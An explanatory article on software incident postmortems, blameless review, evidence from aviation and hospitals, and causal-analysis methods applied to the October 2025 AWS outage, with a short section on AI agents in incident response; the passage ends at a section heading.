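# Root-cause analysis and post-incident learning in software engineering, and their use for autonomous AI systems

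## What happens after a software failure?

Root-cause analysis and post-incident learning are how software teams work out why a system failed and then change something to make the failure less likely to recur. They are a routine part of running any large online service. A bank's app or an online shop depends on many programs that engineers change all the time, and some of the changes break things. An incident is an unplanned event that disrupts a service or causes harm and needs a response. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Incident Review and Postmortem Best Practices* surveyed more than 50 teams and found only one company with no set procedure for incidents, although teams that answer such a survey probably care more about the subject than most.

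The main document is the postmortem, a written review of the incident. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter from the company's handbook on running reliable services, lists its contents as what happened, its impact, what the responders did about it, the root cause or causes, and the follow-up actions. Teams at Google choose their own thresholds for writing one, but the usual triggers are an outage visible to users, any data loss, intervention by an on-call engineer, a slow recovery, and a monitoring failure.

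A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but did not. Hooey's *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2021) describes one from autumn 1974, when a United Airlines crew misunderstood air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountain near Washington. The pilots told their company, but no system existed for warning other airlines. Six weeks later, TWA Flight 514 flew into the same mountain after an identical misunderstanding, and all 92 people aboard died. Software companies mostly ignore their near misses. In the blog post *You're missing your near misses* (Surfing Complexity, 2025), the engineer Lorin Hochstein bets that no technology company puts as much effort into a near miss as into a real incident. This is partly because near misses are far more numerous, and partly because only a handful of people ever learn of each one.

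### The incident cycle

The work runs in a rough order: detection, mitigation, reconstruction, causal analysis, corrective changes, and a check that the changes worked.

Teams learn of a failure from an alarm or from a person who notices something wrong. An alarm is a program that monitors a measurement and alerts the on-call engineer, the team member whose turn it is to respond. In *Incident Management Guide*, Crume, Cepoi and colleagues advise teams to base alarms on what customers experience and generally not on the system's internal behaviour, which is a poor guide to whether users are suffering. They make an exception for hard limits, such as a quota about to run out, because a system that hits one can go from no failures to total failure at once. The on-call engineer confirms the fault and declares an incident, typically in a chat channel or a ticket, and that entry is the first document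 of the cycle.

Mitigation is action that stops the immediate harm, whether or not anyone knows the cause. In a large incident the responders divide the work: an incident commander directs the response, an operations lead works on the system, and a communications lead keeps customers and colleagues informed. They keep a running log of what they see and try. Google's *Incident Response* describes an outage in which European customers of the company's Kubernetes service could not create new clusters of machines for six hours and 40 minutes. The responders did not divide the work this way until two hours after the first alarm, and before then a few engineers investigated separately. By the end, 41 people had appeared in the chat channel, and its log ran to 26,000 words.

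Responders can often limit a software failure before they know its cause. They can roll back (undo) the latest release if the trouble began soon after it, or steer traffic away from a region where the errors cluster. Google's rule is to stop the impact first and look for the cause afterwards. However, a mitigation that works can easily be mistaken for a repair. In May 2017 a developer on the Google Home speaker noticed that a new version was fetching voice-recognition files far too often, and halted its release at a quarter of users. The team blamed a bug it already knew about, raised the limit on requests to the servers and resumed the release. Nine days later customers reported errors, and the team raised the limit again. On the first weekend of June the release reached every device, and half of users' requests failed. A third increase ended the outage, and the team found the actual bug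 only afterwards. Google concludes that the team should have held the release after the first mitigation until it knew the cause.

Once the service is back, the people who took part assemble a timeline from system logs, chat messages, release records and memory. Many companies want the whole analysis within 36 to 48 hours. The engineers' memories are needed because logs may record what someone typed but not why. In *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, published by Kitchen Soap, John Allspaw wants engineers to say what they did and when, what effects they saw, and what they had expected and assumed. They give this account without fear of punishment, which practitioners call blameless review. The timeline then goes into the draft postmortem.

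The same group does the causal analysis, and senior engineers check the result. A contributing factor is a condition that helped cause the incident or made it worse, but was not sufficient alone. A root cause is the factor whose removal would supposedly prevent a recurrence, though investigators dispute whether there is ever just one. IFALPA's *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), a position paper from the international pilots' federation, recommends that reports name only contributing factors. At Google, the senior reviewers check whether the analysis went deep enough and whether the planned fixes have the right priority. The team then circulates the finished postmortem and files it with the earlier ones.

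A corrective change is a change to code, configuration, tools, permissions, procedures or training that a team makes because of an incident. Each one normally becomes a ticket in the work queue of the team that owns the system. The Kubernetes outage produced 28 of them. According to Crume and colleagues, Google's teams agree on target completion times and then weigh the tickets against work on new features. By contrast, Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, no longer tracks action items from its reviews, because its engineers noticed that the lists mostly held work they were going to do anyway.

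The last step is to check that the change worked. The team that made the change is the natural choice to do this, and would record a test result or a later measurement on the ticket. The common procedure that The Pragmatic Engineer draws from its survey stops one step earlier, at tracking the tickets, although a closed ticket shows only that somebody did the work.

### An invented example

In this invented case, a web shop runs on 20 servers, each of which is allowed up to 100 database connections at once. When all the connections are busy, the next customer's request waits. An engineer tidying the settings copies in a value from the test system, which lowers the limit from 100 to 10, and checkout fails for 47 minutes.

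| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:02 | The new setting goes live on all 20 servers |
| 14:06 | Customers fill the ten connections on each server; checkouts begin to time out |
| 14:15 | The first customer complains to the support desk |
| 14:29 | After a dozen complaints, support calls the on-call engineer, who declares an incident |
| 14:33 | The first alarm goes off, for high memory use on the servers |
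| 14:41 | The engineer sees that a release went out just before the trouble and starts to undo it |
| 14:53 | The old setting is back everywhere and checkouts succeed |

At 14:41 the engineer knew nothing about connection limits, but the timing of the release was reason enough to undo it. The next morning, the team found the cause by comparing the two versions of the settings file. They also learned why the alarms were so late. The database alarm tracked workload, which was lower than usual because most customers were stuck in a queue. The other alarm tracked memory use, and went off only after waiting requests had piled up for nearly half an hour. The incident would meet several of Google's triggers for a postmortem, since customers saw it, an engineer had to roll back a release, and the monitoring missed it.

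The postmortem might propose three corrective changes. First, the release tool could refuse any connection limit below 50 unless a second engineer confirms it. This would have stopped this mistake but wouldn't catch a bad value in another setting. Second, the team could add an alarm on the share of checkouts that succeed. The alarm wouldn't prevent failures, but if it had alerted the engineer at 14:09 and the response had taken as long as it did, the outage would have lasted 27 minutes. Third, the shop could adopt staged release, which applies a change to a small share of machines first and stops if measurements worsen. With one server in 20 affected, roughly one checkout in 20 would have failed. Staged release would also need to monitor checkout success, as in the second change, because a system that monitored only the database's workload would have detected no problem and continued the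 release.

The changes in this case are easy to check. Someone can enter a limit of 10 in a rehearsal to see whether the tool rejects it, then make test checkouts fail on purpose to see whether the alarm goes off. If the engineer had spotted the wrong value at 14:04, two minutes before the connections filled up, the incident would have been a near miss, and quite possibly nobody would have written a postmortem.

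### Where the practice came from

Factories and airlines used these practices long before software teams did. Toyota traces its production system to the looms of its founder Sakichi Toyoda, who in 1896 developed one that stopped by itself when a thread broke. On Toyota's car lines, workers who see a defect pull a cord to halt production so that the plant can deal with the fault and keep it from recurring. Aviation got common international standards for accident inquiries in 1951, and ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2001) records that a 1975 amendment added the objective of an investigation. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that the sole objective today is prevention, not apportioning blame or liability. After the TWA crash, NASA and the US aviation regulator opened a confidential reporting system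 in April 1976, which has since received more than two million reports, including near misses, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. The role of incident commander comes from firefighters, who devised their command system for wildfires in 1968. Web companies took up these ideas in the 2010s. Google devoted a company-wide meeting to the postmortem in 2014, and Etsy's *Blameless problem solving* describes meetings at the online marketplace in which employees build a shared timeline, draw lessons from it and recommend changes.

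### AI agents in the cycle

For most of this history, people investigated and repaired failures, while automation sent alerts and ran fixed scripts. That has begun to change with AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and permissions. The trace records a run's inputs, its tool calls and their results, and any reasoning the model wrote down. An agent can now investigate an incident, cause one, or write the fix.

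Google's AI Operator is the first responder to production alarms. *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how it runs several investigations in parallel, drawing on examples of how engineers handled similar incidents, then settles on a cause and picks a mitigation. A person has to approve the choice for critical operations, but the agent acts alone on minor incidents. It then waits to see whether the alarm clears, and investigates again if it does not. When it cannot find the cause, it hands the case to an engineer, along with everything it has tried. AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, and Google stores the trace of every run. A shorter article by Malesevic and Heiser from May 2026, also titled *AI in SRE*, mentions other agents that draft postmortems and the notes that one engineer hands to the next.

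An agent that can alter a live system can also break it. In the shop, an agent could have copied the wrong connection limit as easily as the engineer did. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect an agent's mistakes to spread further and faster than a human's before anyone can step in, because of the agent's speed and scale. AI tools can also contribute to failures indirectly by letting developers produce far more code than before. More code brings more chances to introduce a fault, as Malesevic and Heiser acknowledge.

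Google's agents already turn incidents into new playbooks, the written instructions that on-call engineers follow. In the white paper, Papapanagiotou and colleagues call for AI systems that also repair the code, by writing and deploying a narrow patch that leaves other changes in place. Their reason is that AI-assisted developers now submit a very large number of changes. If dozens have followed the faulty one, a rollback to the last good version may also remove security patches that arrived in between. They also give an example of correcting an agent itself. After AI Operator misdiagnosed an incident, a second model criticised its reasoning and filed a bug report with a plan for improving it.

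One agent could in principle fill all three roles by cutting the shop's connection limit, diagnosing the failure and writing the check against the next one. If it misunderstood something when it changed the limit, it might repeat the mistake in the check. Google's rule against a version of this in software development requires the agent that writes the code to be strictly isolated from the agent that writes the tests or reviews the result.

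## Does removing blame make people report more?

In the invented web shop, only the engineer who changed the connection limit could explain why the wrong value looked right. Perhaps the test and live settings files looked alike, or the whole team believed the release tool checked such values. Blameless review is a way to get that explanation. Its supporters argue that people who fear punishment withhold such details, and that the organisation then fixes the wrong thing.

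John Allspaw made this argument in a 2012 essay for Etsy, which he reposted on his blog, Kitchen Soap, in 2013. He describes a cycle in which an engineer contributes to a failure and managers punish, shame or retrain that person. Other engineers then trust the managers less and stop giving details of what they did and saw. Managers know less about how people really work, hidden weaknesses stay in place, and further errors become more likely. In the shop, a frightened engineer might admit to a slip but not mention the look-alike files. The team would tell everyone to be careful, and someone else would eventually copy the same value.

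The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues in *Just culture* (2008) that threats of punishment deter people from reporting errors, not from making them. He was replying to the editor of a leading aviation magazine, who had made the usual argument that punishment is a deterrent. In 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and 110 people died, after mechanics had loaded oxygen generators without safety caps into the hold. The editor wrote that people must have some fear of prosecution for not doing their jobs correctly. Penalties may or may not have a similar effect on AI models.

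This dispute is partly about whether people know that they are taking a risk. The Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) quotes both sides. The American Law Institute holds that the prospect of punishment gives people an extra motive to take care. The legal scholars Robinson and Grall answer that a negligent person doesn't know about the danger, and so arguably can't be deterred. Fear could still make people check their work more often, but Dekker cites research suggesting that the anxiety also distracts them from their work.

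### Blaming and blameless wording

One of Google's outages shows how wording affects the remedy. Engineers were retiring a rack of machines when the automation failed partway, so they ran it again. The first run had already erased the machines, so the list of machines to erase was now empty, and a bug made the software treat an empty list as "no filter". Within minutes, it erased the disks of every machine of that type worldwide.

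Google's example of a bad postmortem for this outage holds one engineer solely responsible, uses the phrase "careless ignorance", and proposes to "make humans less error-prone". The good version describes the gaps in the design and proposes preventing any single operation from affecting servers in more than one group. A team can test whether it has made that change, but would struggle to test whether its engineers have become less error-prone.

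Google also pairs blaming remarks with better ones, paraphrased here:

| Situation | Blaming | Blameless |
|---|---|---|
| An on-call engineer had missed a training session, which prolonged an outage | Why isn't the manager making sure that people finish their training? | Should people finish this training before they go on call? Could we remind them to ask for help when stuck? |
| An executive discusses an outage | Somebody must have seen this coming. Why did you ignore them? | Did we have any warnings, and what made us dismiss them? |

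The blameless remarks still include awkward facts such as the missed training, which the speaker treats as a weakness in how the team prepares people for the job.

### Honest error, risky behaviour and recklessness

A complete amnesty would also protect people who ignore danger on purpose. Just culture is meant to protect honest reports while keeping sanctions for such conduct. In his foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's guide, the psychologist James Reason faults the older "no-blame" idea for failing to confront people who wilfully and often repeatedly take risks. He writes that aviation organisations that sort unsafe acts by culpability judge only about 10 per cent of the acts contributing to bad events as culpable. If so, people could report the great majority of unsafe acts without fear of sanctions.

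In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who helped bring just culture into American hospitals, distinguishes three kinds of conduct. Human error is inadvertent, like drifting above the speed limit. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut that seems justified at the time, as when a nurse skips an identity check because she knows the patient. Reckless behaviour is a choice to put others in harm's way, such as drunk driving. A decision chart from the American hospital group UMMS (2020) recommends consoling the person after an error, coaching them after at-risk behaviour, and considering corrective action after recklessness. In all three cases, managers should also look for a failure in the system.

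Marx wants organisations to judge a person's choice regardless of the harm it caused. A surgeon who recklessly skips a safety check should face the same response whether or not the patient suffers. Investigators can also apply a substitution test, in which they ask whether a colleague with similar training would probably have done the same, given how things looked at the time. If so, blame is inappropriate. The shop's engineer would probably pass, at least if others on the team also copied settings between files.

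Other cases are harder to judge. Marx estimates that doctors on their rounds follow hand-washing rules about half the time. An outsider might call this reckless, but hospitals have come to accept it. Dekker goes further and argues that culpability is a judgement people make afterwards, rather than a property of the act itself. He describes a British surgeon in New Zealand who faced manslaughter charges after three patients died. The deaths could also be blamed on a failure to check surgeons arriving from abroad, or on the hospital for giving the surgeon medical students instead of regular junior staff. Each explanation leads to a different remedy, so for Dekker the important question is who gets to decide whether an act is culpable.

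Dekker accepts that somebody has to draw the line between honest mistakes and recklessness. Allspaw thinks managers can't draw it without the engineers who do the work, and the Global Aviation Information Network suggests a panel from safety, operations, management and human resources. *Just Culture Guidance Material for Interfacing with the Judicial* (2022), written for European air traffic control, recommends deciding carefully, and preferably in advance, who will draw it. That seems right, because a published definition of recklessness won't reassure a worried engineer who doesn't know who will apply it.

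### Evidence from hospitals

In a well-known 1996 study of eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson predicted that better-led teams would have fewer drug errors, but investigators detected more errors in those teams. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her paper, trained investigators spent six months looking for errors in two teaching hospitals by reading patient charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential reports. The units' error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists returned a survey about their units. The correlation between a unit's error rate and its rating of the nurse manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the units ranked in the same order on both measures.

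Edmondson's explanation is that staff in the well-led units were more willing to reveal errors. The breakdown by source supports this. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors that came to light only through voluntary reports, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that chart review also found. Unpreventable harmful drug reactions were not linked to leadership, so the well-led units probably weren't just recording more of everything. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, ranked the units by openness in a similar order, with one unit clearly out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

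However, eight units is a very small sample. The survey item closest to blame, on whether a unit holds mistakes against people, had a weaker correlation of 0.44, which was not statistically significant. Edmondson also compared teams as they were, and did not test whether removing blame from a punitive team changed how much it reported.

### Evidence from aviation

Aviation allows a before-and-after comparison because governments have changed the rules. The US aviation regulator set up a reporting scheme in response to the 1974 TWA crash and received no reports, according to General Aviation News (2012). Pilots would not admit mistakes to a regulator that could take away their licences. A NASA system replaced the scheme. Under it, a pilot who reports an inadvertent, non-criminal violation within ten days can escape the penalty, though not the finding of a violation, according to Dyer's *Aviation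 Safety and Reporting System (ASRS) in Jeopardy*. Pilots can use this protection once every five years.

A rule change in 1997 required Denmark's aviation authority to disclose the contents of incident reports under freedom of information law. The next year it received half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation from the authority. A new law in 2001 reversed this. People who report an incident within 72 hours are exempt from punishment unless it involves an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024). It also became an offence to reveal a reporter's identity or fail to report an incident.

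Reports from Danish air traffic controllers then rose from 15 to 980 in a year, which probably makes the effect look larger than it was. The earlier 15 all concerned aircraft that had come too close together. Reports of that kind roughly tripled, to between 40 and 50, and most of the others covered problems that controllers had not previously reported. Pilots already had a reporting system, and their reports rose by over 75 per cent, according to Denmark's own account in ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

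The law made reporting compulsory and safe at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. The fall after 1997 is clearer evidence for the effect of confidentiality, because reporting was voluntary both before and after the disclosure. In a similar case in the Netherlands, an airliner at Amsterdam abandoned its take-off in 1998 when the pilots saw another aircraft being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court. The controllers received no punishment, but incident reports still fell by half, according to Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, as cited by the journalist Moxon. *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code* (Houtman, 2009), a thesis by a former Dutch aviation police officer, also links prosecution to less willingness to report, based on 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires.

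In each of these cases, reporting rose when reporters were protected and fell when they were exposed, and the changes were large. Protection from punishment very likely increases reporting. Its separate effect is hard to estimate because none of the cases has a comparison group, and publicity or new reporting forms may account for part of the changes.

### More reports and fewer accidents

It is much harder to show that the extra reports made flying or medicine safer. A rise in reports can mean more danger or more openness, and a fall can be just as ambiguous. In *Aviation Safety*, a briefing for the US Congress, Moore (1987) describes how, after the government fired most of its striking air traffic controllers in 1981, the regulator cited falling reports of near collisions as a sign that flying was safe. Many reports had never reached the regulator's database, and it later raised its count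 for 1984 from 299 to 589. In 1985 pilots reported 758 near collisions, but there were 24 actual collisions, the second-lowest total in 20 years.

Edmondson's study has the same problem. She acknowledges that she cannot separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected, so the more open units may have been safer or more dangerous than the others.

One encouraging set of figures comes from Denmark, where reports showed that private aircraft were entering runways when they shouldn't, mostly at a single airport with a complicated layout. The authority ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Christensen gives 23 such incidents in 2002, 52 in 2003, and then a steady fall to 9 in 2006. Total reports averaged about 3,700 a year over the period, close to the 2002 figure, so a general decline in reporting probably doesn't explain the fall, though private pilots may have reported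 less or flown less. In software, Google writes that a truly blameless culture leads to more reliable systems, but it bases this on experience and gives no figures. Reports can improve safety only if somebody acts on them, and separate evidence is needed to show whether reviews prevent repeat failures.

### Objections

Allspaw writes on Kitchen Soap that engineers in a blameless review still have to account for what they did and then help make the company safer. This is his answer to the many people who suspect that such reviews let careless engineers escape responsibility. Dekker calls this forward-looking accountability, which means working out what needs to change and who must change it. Denmark's system also provides for people who can no longer do the job safely. If a report reveals a lack of competence, investigators may give the reporter's name to management, and the employer can retrain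 the person or take them off duty, though not as a punishment.

This answer is good for honest mistakes but weaker for someone who keeps taking the same dangerous shortcut after coaching. Marx would not let that person stay. But every exception makes protection less certain, because people cannot be sure how others will classify what they report. The Global Aviation Information Network therefore advises organisations to keep the department that collects reports separate from the one that imposes discipline.

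Another objection, which Allspaw largely concedes, is that people blame one another whatever the policy. People who know how an incident ended tend to think the outcome was obvious all along, and they explain other people's mistakes by character more readily than by circumstances. Marx finds that hospital staff judge the same hand-washing lapse differently depending on whether a doctor or a nurse commits it. But blameless review doesn't require people to stop thinking this way. A facilitator can redirect a blaming question, and a company can refuse to punish honest error. The Danish law didn't protect controllers from their colleagues' opinions, but the controllers still reported far more than before.

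Managers may also adopt the vocabulary without changing their practices. ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior Are Key* describes hospital leaders who can define the three kinds of conduct correctly but whose personnel policies still discipline staff unfairly. Infection Control Today's *Patient Safety Improves When Leaders Walk Safety Talk* covers a study that asked 54 Belgian nursing teams whether head nurses' actions matched their words, then examined error reporting six months later. Relias Media's *Nurses speak up when they feel safe, study says* reports that nurses who felt safe admitting a mistake to their supervisors were more likely to report it.

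A company-wide announcement is therefore unlikely to be enough. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, Edmondson said that openness varied between units of the same hospital and depended on particular doctors and nurse managers. A rough check for a software team is whether its members volunteer mistakes that nobody else would have noticed. *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made* describes people at Etsy emailing colleagues, sometimes the whole company, to explain a mistake they had made and how to avoid it. This is only an anecdote, but engineers who expected punishment would be unlikely to send such emails.

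## How do investigators find causes, and is there ever a single root cause?

Even when everyone gives an honest account, a team still has to work out which of the many events before a failure contributed to it. Investigators have several methods for this, and their choice affects what they decide to fix. The October 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, is a good case for comparing these methods because the company published a detailed account of it.

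### The AWS disruption of October 2025

Many companies run their software on AWS's machines, and many of AWS's own services store data in DynamoDB, an AWS database. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which translates names into machines' numerical addresses. Late on 19 October, DynamoDB's DNS entry for the Northern Virginia region became empty, and programs could no longer open connections to the database there. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

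AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) attributes the blank entry to a race condition, a fault that appears only when processes happen to run in an unlucky order. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently of one another, so that updates continue if one copy fails. That night, things went wrong in five steps:

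1. One Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a faster Enactor applied the newest.
3. The slow Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's regional entry and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, and the result was now out of date.
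4. The fast Enactor had finished and was running a clean-up, which deletes very old plans. It deleted the slow Enactor's plan, which was now the one in use, and the entry lost all its addresses.
5. The deletion left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from applying further plans, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

Customers could reach DynamoDB again by 2:40 a.m., just under three hours after the trouble began, but the whole disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours. One reason is that AWS manages its physical servers through short leases, which it renews with the help of DynamoDB. The leases ran out while the database was unreachable, and AWS can't start a customer's new virtual machine on a server without a lease. When the database came back, the lease system had so many leases to renew that they expired again before it could finish. Engineers had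 no established procedure for this. They slowed the incoming work, restarted some of the system's machines, and had every lease back by 5:28 a.m.

By then a backlog had built up in the system that connects new virtual machines to the network. Some of the new machines had no connection yet, so automatic health checks failed on equipment that was working. A safeguard then took healthy capacity out of service, until engineers disabled the safeguard at 9:36 a.m.

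### Five whys

The simplest method is to ask why the failure happened, then why that happened, and so on about five times. Atlassian's *In defense of 5 whys* credits it to Sakichi Toyoda, the inventor of the self-stopping loom. For the AWS disruption, the questions might go like this:

1. Why couldn't programs reach DynamoDB? Its DNS entry was blank.
2. Why was the entry blank? The clean-up had deleted the plan in use.
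3. Why was the plan in use old enough to delete? A slow Enactor had just written it over a newer one.
4. Why did the Enactor apply an old plan? It relied on an age check from before the delay.
5. Why did it check only once? AWS doesn't explain, but it does write that updates normally finish quickly, so one check would nearly always have been enough.

This suggests one corrective change, checking the plan's age again immediately before each write. The five-line reasoning is easy to follow, but someone else could have answered the second question by saying that the clean-up selected plans by age without considering whether they were in use. That answer would lead to a rule against deleting any plan in use. An investigator who began by asking why customers still couldn't start new machines at 4 a.m. would have traced the problem to the lease system, and might never have proposed a change to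 the Enactors.

A popular classroom example, usually told about the Washington Monument but based on the Lincoln Memorial, has the same weakness. In the usual version, harsh chemicals used to clean off pigeon droppings were damaging the monument. The pigeons came for the spiders, the spiders came for the midges, and the midges came because the monument was the first to light up at dusk. The solution was to turn the lights on an hour later. In fact, water caused the damage, and the pigeons had little to do with it. The later lighting did cut the number of midges by about 85 per cent. But the chain from chemicals to midges left out the tourists who had travelled hundreds of miles to take photographs. They complained every day, and the lights went back to their old schedule.

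In *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)* (Kitchen Soap, 2014), John Allspaw adds that asking "why" too easily turns into asking "who". He criticizes a chain that software teams often use to learn the method. A server failed because someone used an obscure subsystem wrongly, the engineer didn't know how to use it, and the engineer's manager hadn't provided enough training. The team learns that training matters, but not what the engineer did or why it seemed right to them. Allspaw would ask how the work went, to get the fuller account he wants from a blameless review. The AWS chain involves only software, so it is less likely to lead to blame, but it could still have ended with whoever wrote the age check.

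NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022) recommends the method only for simple problems. It calls the result "very superficial" and advises against using five whys as a main technique for safety incidents in complex systems. This advice seems about right for software too. Five whys would do for at least a first look at a typo in a settings file, but it is a poor way to investigate a fourteen-hour outage.

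### Diagrams and fault trees

A cause-and-effect diagram, also called a fishbone or Ishikawa diagram, lets a team record several possible explanations at once. The team writes the failure at the end of a horizontal line and draws a branch for each category of cause, such as software, procedures, testing and monitoring. They then add possible causes to each branch. For AWS, the software branch would hold the single age check and the clean-up, and the procedures branch would hold the missing instructions for the lease system. The diagram encourages people to look beyond their first idea, but it doesn't show which causes had to occur together or which could have brought the service down alone.

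Fault trees show how causes combine to produce a failure. The analyst puts the failure at the top and works downwards, listing the immediate causes of each event. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins them when all must occur. In *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, written for NASA, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) insist on taking one small step at a time. In one of their examples, part E receives a signal from part D, which receives it from B or C. If E gets no signal, the immediate cause is that D sent nothing. Either D has broken or it received no signal, which requires both B and C to have sent nothing. An analyst who jumped straight to "D received no signal" would overlook the chance that D itself had broken.

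The gates also allow a calculation. If the events are independent, meaning that one doesn't make another more or less likely, the rules are:

- AND: P(A and C) = P(A) × P(C)
- OR: P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

The OR rule works out the chance that neither event happens and subtracts it from one.

Suppose that in any month the web shop has a 0.02 chance that an engineer types in a dangerous connection limit (A) and a 0.03 chance that a script copies one from the test system (B). The release tool should reject such values, but there is a 0.1 chance that its check isn't working that month (C). An outage requires A or B, together with C:

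(1 − 0.98 × 0.97) × 0.1 = 0.0494 × 0.1 = 0.00494

That is about one outage in 17 years. But suppose the engineers, the script and the check all take the range of safe limits from the same document, and the document is wrong. The same error then produces the bad limit and makes the check accept it, so A, B and C are no longer independent. The AND rule must now use the probability that the check fails *given* a bad limit. If that is 0.5, the monthly risk is 0.0494 × 0.5 = 0.0247, or about one outage every three and a half years. The check might still fail in only a tenth of all months, so engineers could not detect the problem from its overall failure rate.

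Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that analysts who leave out shared causes can seriously underestimate the risk. Their examples include valves that someone installed backwards and nobody tested afterwards. Google requires separate agents to write the code and its tests, which guards against a shared cause of this kind.

In a fault tree for the AWS disruption, an AND gate under "DNS entry goes blank" would join two events, the use of an old plan and its deletion by the clean-up. Preventing either would have kept the entry from going blank. The tree therefore shows both the age check and the clean-up as places to act, whereas the chain of whys led to only one of them. It also shows that the clean-up was working normally. Under the NASA handbook's "No Miracles" rule, if a part passes a fault along by working normally, the analyst must assume that it works normally, not that it will happen to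 fail and stop the fault.

Fault trees are less useful for estimating the chance of such an event in advance. AWS describes the race condition as latent, and nobody can assign a probability to a fault they don't know about. Adding detail to a tree doesn't necessarily help. Stamatelatos and colleagues have seen more trees that were too deep than too shallow. For example, a valve has over a hundred parts, but data on how often each part fails are scarce or don't exist, so they normally wouldn't break the valve down further.

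### CAST

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. In her model, each level of an organisation has to keep the level below it within safe limits. Operators control equipment, managers control how operators work, and regulators oversee companies. Her method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP, the name of the model), is a way to find out why each level failed to do this. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) sets out nine steps, which investigators can take in any convenient order:

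1. Identify the system and the hazard.
2. State the safety limits that should have prevented the hazard.
3. Map who or what was supposed to enforce those limits, and what feedback they received.
4. List the events that led directly to the loss.
5. Work out why the physical controls didn't stop it.
6. Move up level by level, and ask why each one allowed the poor control below it.
7. Look for failures of communication and coordination between levels.
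8. Look for changes over time that weakened the controls.
9. Recommend changes.

At each level, the investigator records who was responsible for what, which actions were unsafe, what pressures people were under, and what they believed about the state of the system, which is called their process model. Software has a process model too, which is the data it acts on. The slow Enactor's process model included the result of an age check that was no longer true.

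MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* presents Comair pilot Paul Nelson's analysis of Comair Flight 5191, which took off from the wrong runway at Lexington in 2006. Nothing on the aircraft had failed, but the runway was too short for it. The pilots had missed the signs and chatted when the rules required silence. An investigation could easily have stopped at those errors, but Nelson also asked why the pilots believed they were in the right place.

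Building work had changed the route to the runway, and the pilots' chart didn't show the change. The airport had faxed a notice to Comair, but the airline left it out of the flight papers because it expected the airport's recorded broadcast to include such notices. The controllers had left some of them out. The airport assumed that the notices worked and that confused pilots would complain. One tired controller was doing two jobs and didn't see the mistake. The rule requiring two controllers had been given only verbally, and local managers took it as a preference. Retraining the crew would not have fixed any of these problems.

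A CAST analysis of the AWS disruption might look like this:

| Level | Responsibility | Why control failed | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enactors | Apply only the newest plan | The age check was out of date | Check again before each write |
| Clean-up | Delete plans nobody needs | It went by age, although the plan was in use | Refuse to delete a plan in use |
| Lease and network systems | Keep servers and new machines ready for customers | They had more work than they could finish in time | Limit incoming work by the length of the queue |
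| Health checks | Remove faulty equipment | They failed on healthy equipment | Limit how much capacity they can remove |
| Engineers responding | Restore service | They had no procedure for the lease collapse | Write one and rehearse it |
| Teams that design and test the systems | Find such faults before customers do | AWS doesn't explain | Test recovery as well as normal running |

The changes AWS announced are closer to this table than to the result of the five whys. The company switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against wrong plans. It also promised to limit how much capacity health checks can remove, add tests of lease recovery, and better control incoming work in the network system.

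CAST would go furthest in the last row. An investigator inside AWS could ask why so many services depended on one database in one region, who had accepted that risk, and what they knew about it. AWS's public account covers little of this, beyond explaining that a single plan for the whole region makes capacity easier to manage. Leveson notes that investigators who apply her method to a finished accident report often find that nobody collected the information they need.

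CAST's drawbacks are the amount of work it takes and the number of problems it finds. Leveson's worked example is an invented chemical leak that begins with rainwater in a tank, and the analysis extends to the plant manager, head office, the fire brigade, the city council, and residents who didn't attend planning hearings. A software team would run out of time before it could act on a list like that. The worked examples show that CAST finds more to fix than simpler methods do, but they can't show whether fixing it all prevents more accidents.

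Teams that want a simpler method can use AcciMap, a diagram that arranges contributing factors by level, from government down to equipment, and links them with arrows. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) lists AcciMap and CAST among the four systems methods that safety researchers use most often.

### The case against a single root cause

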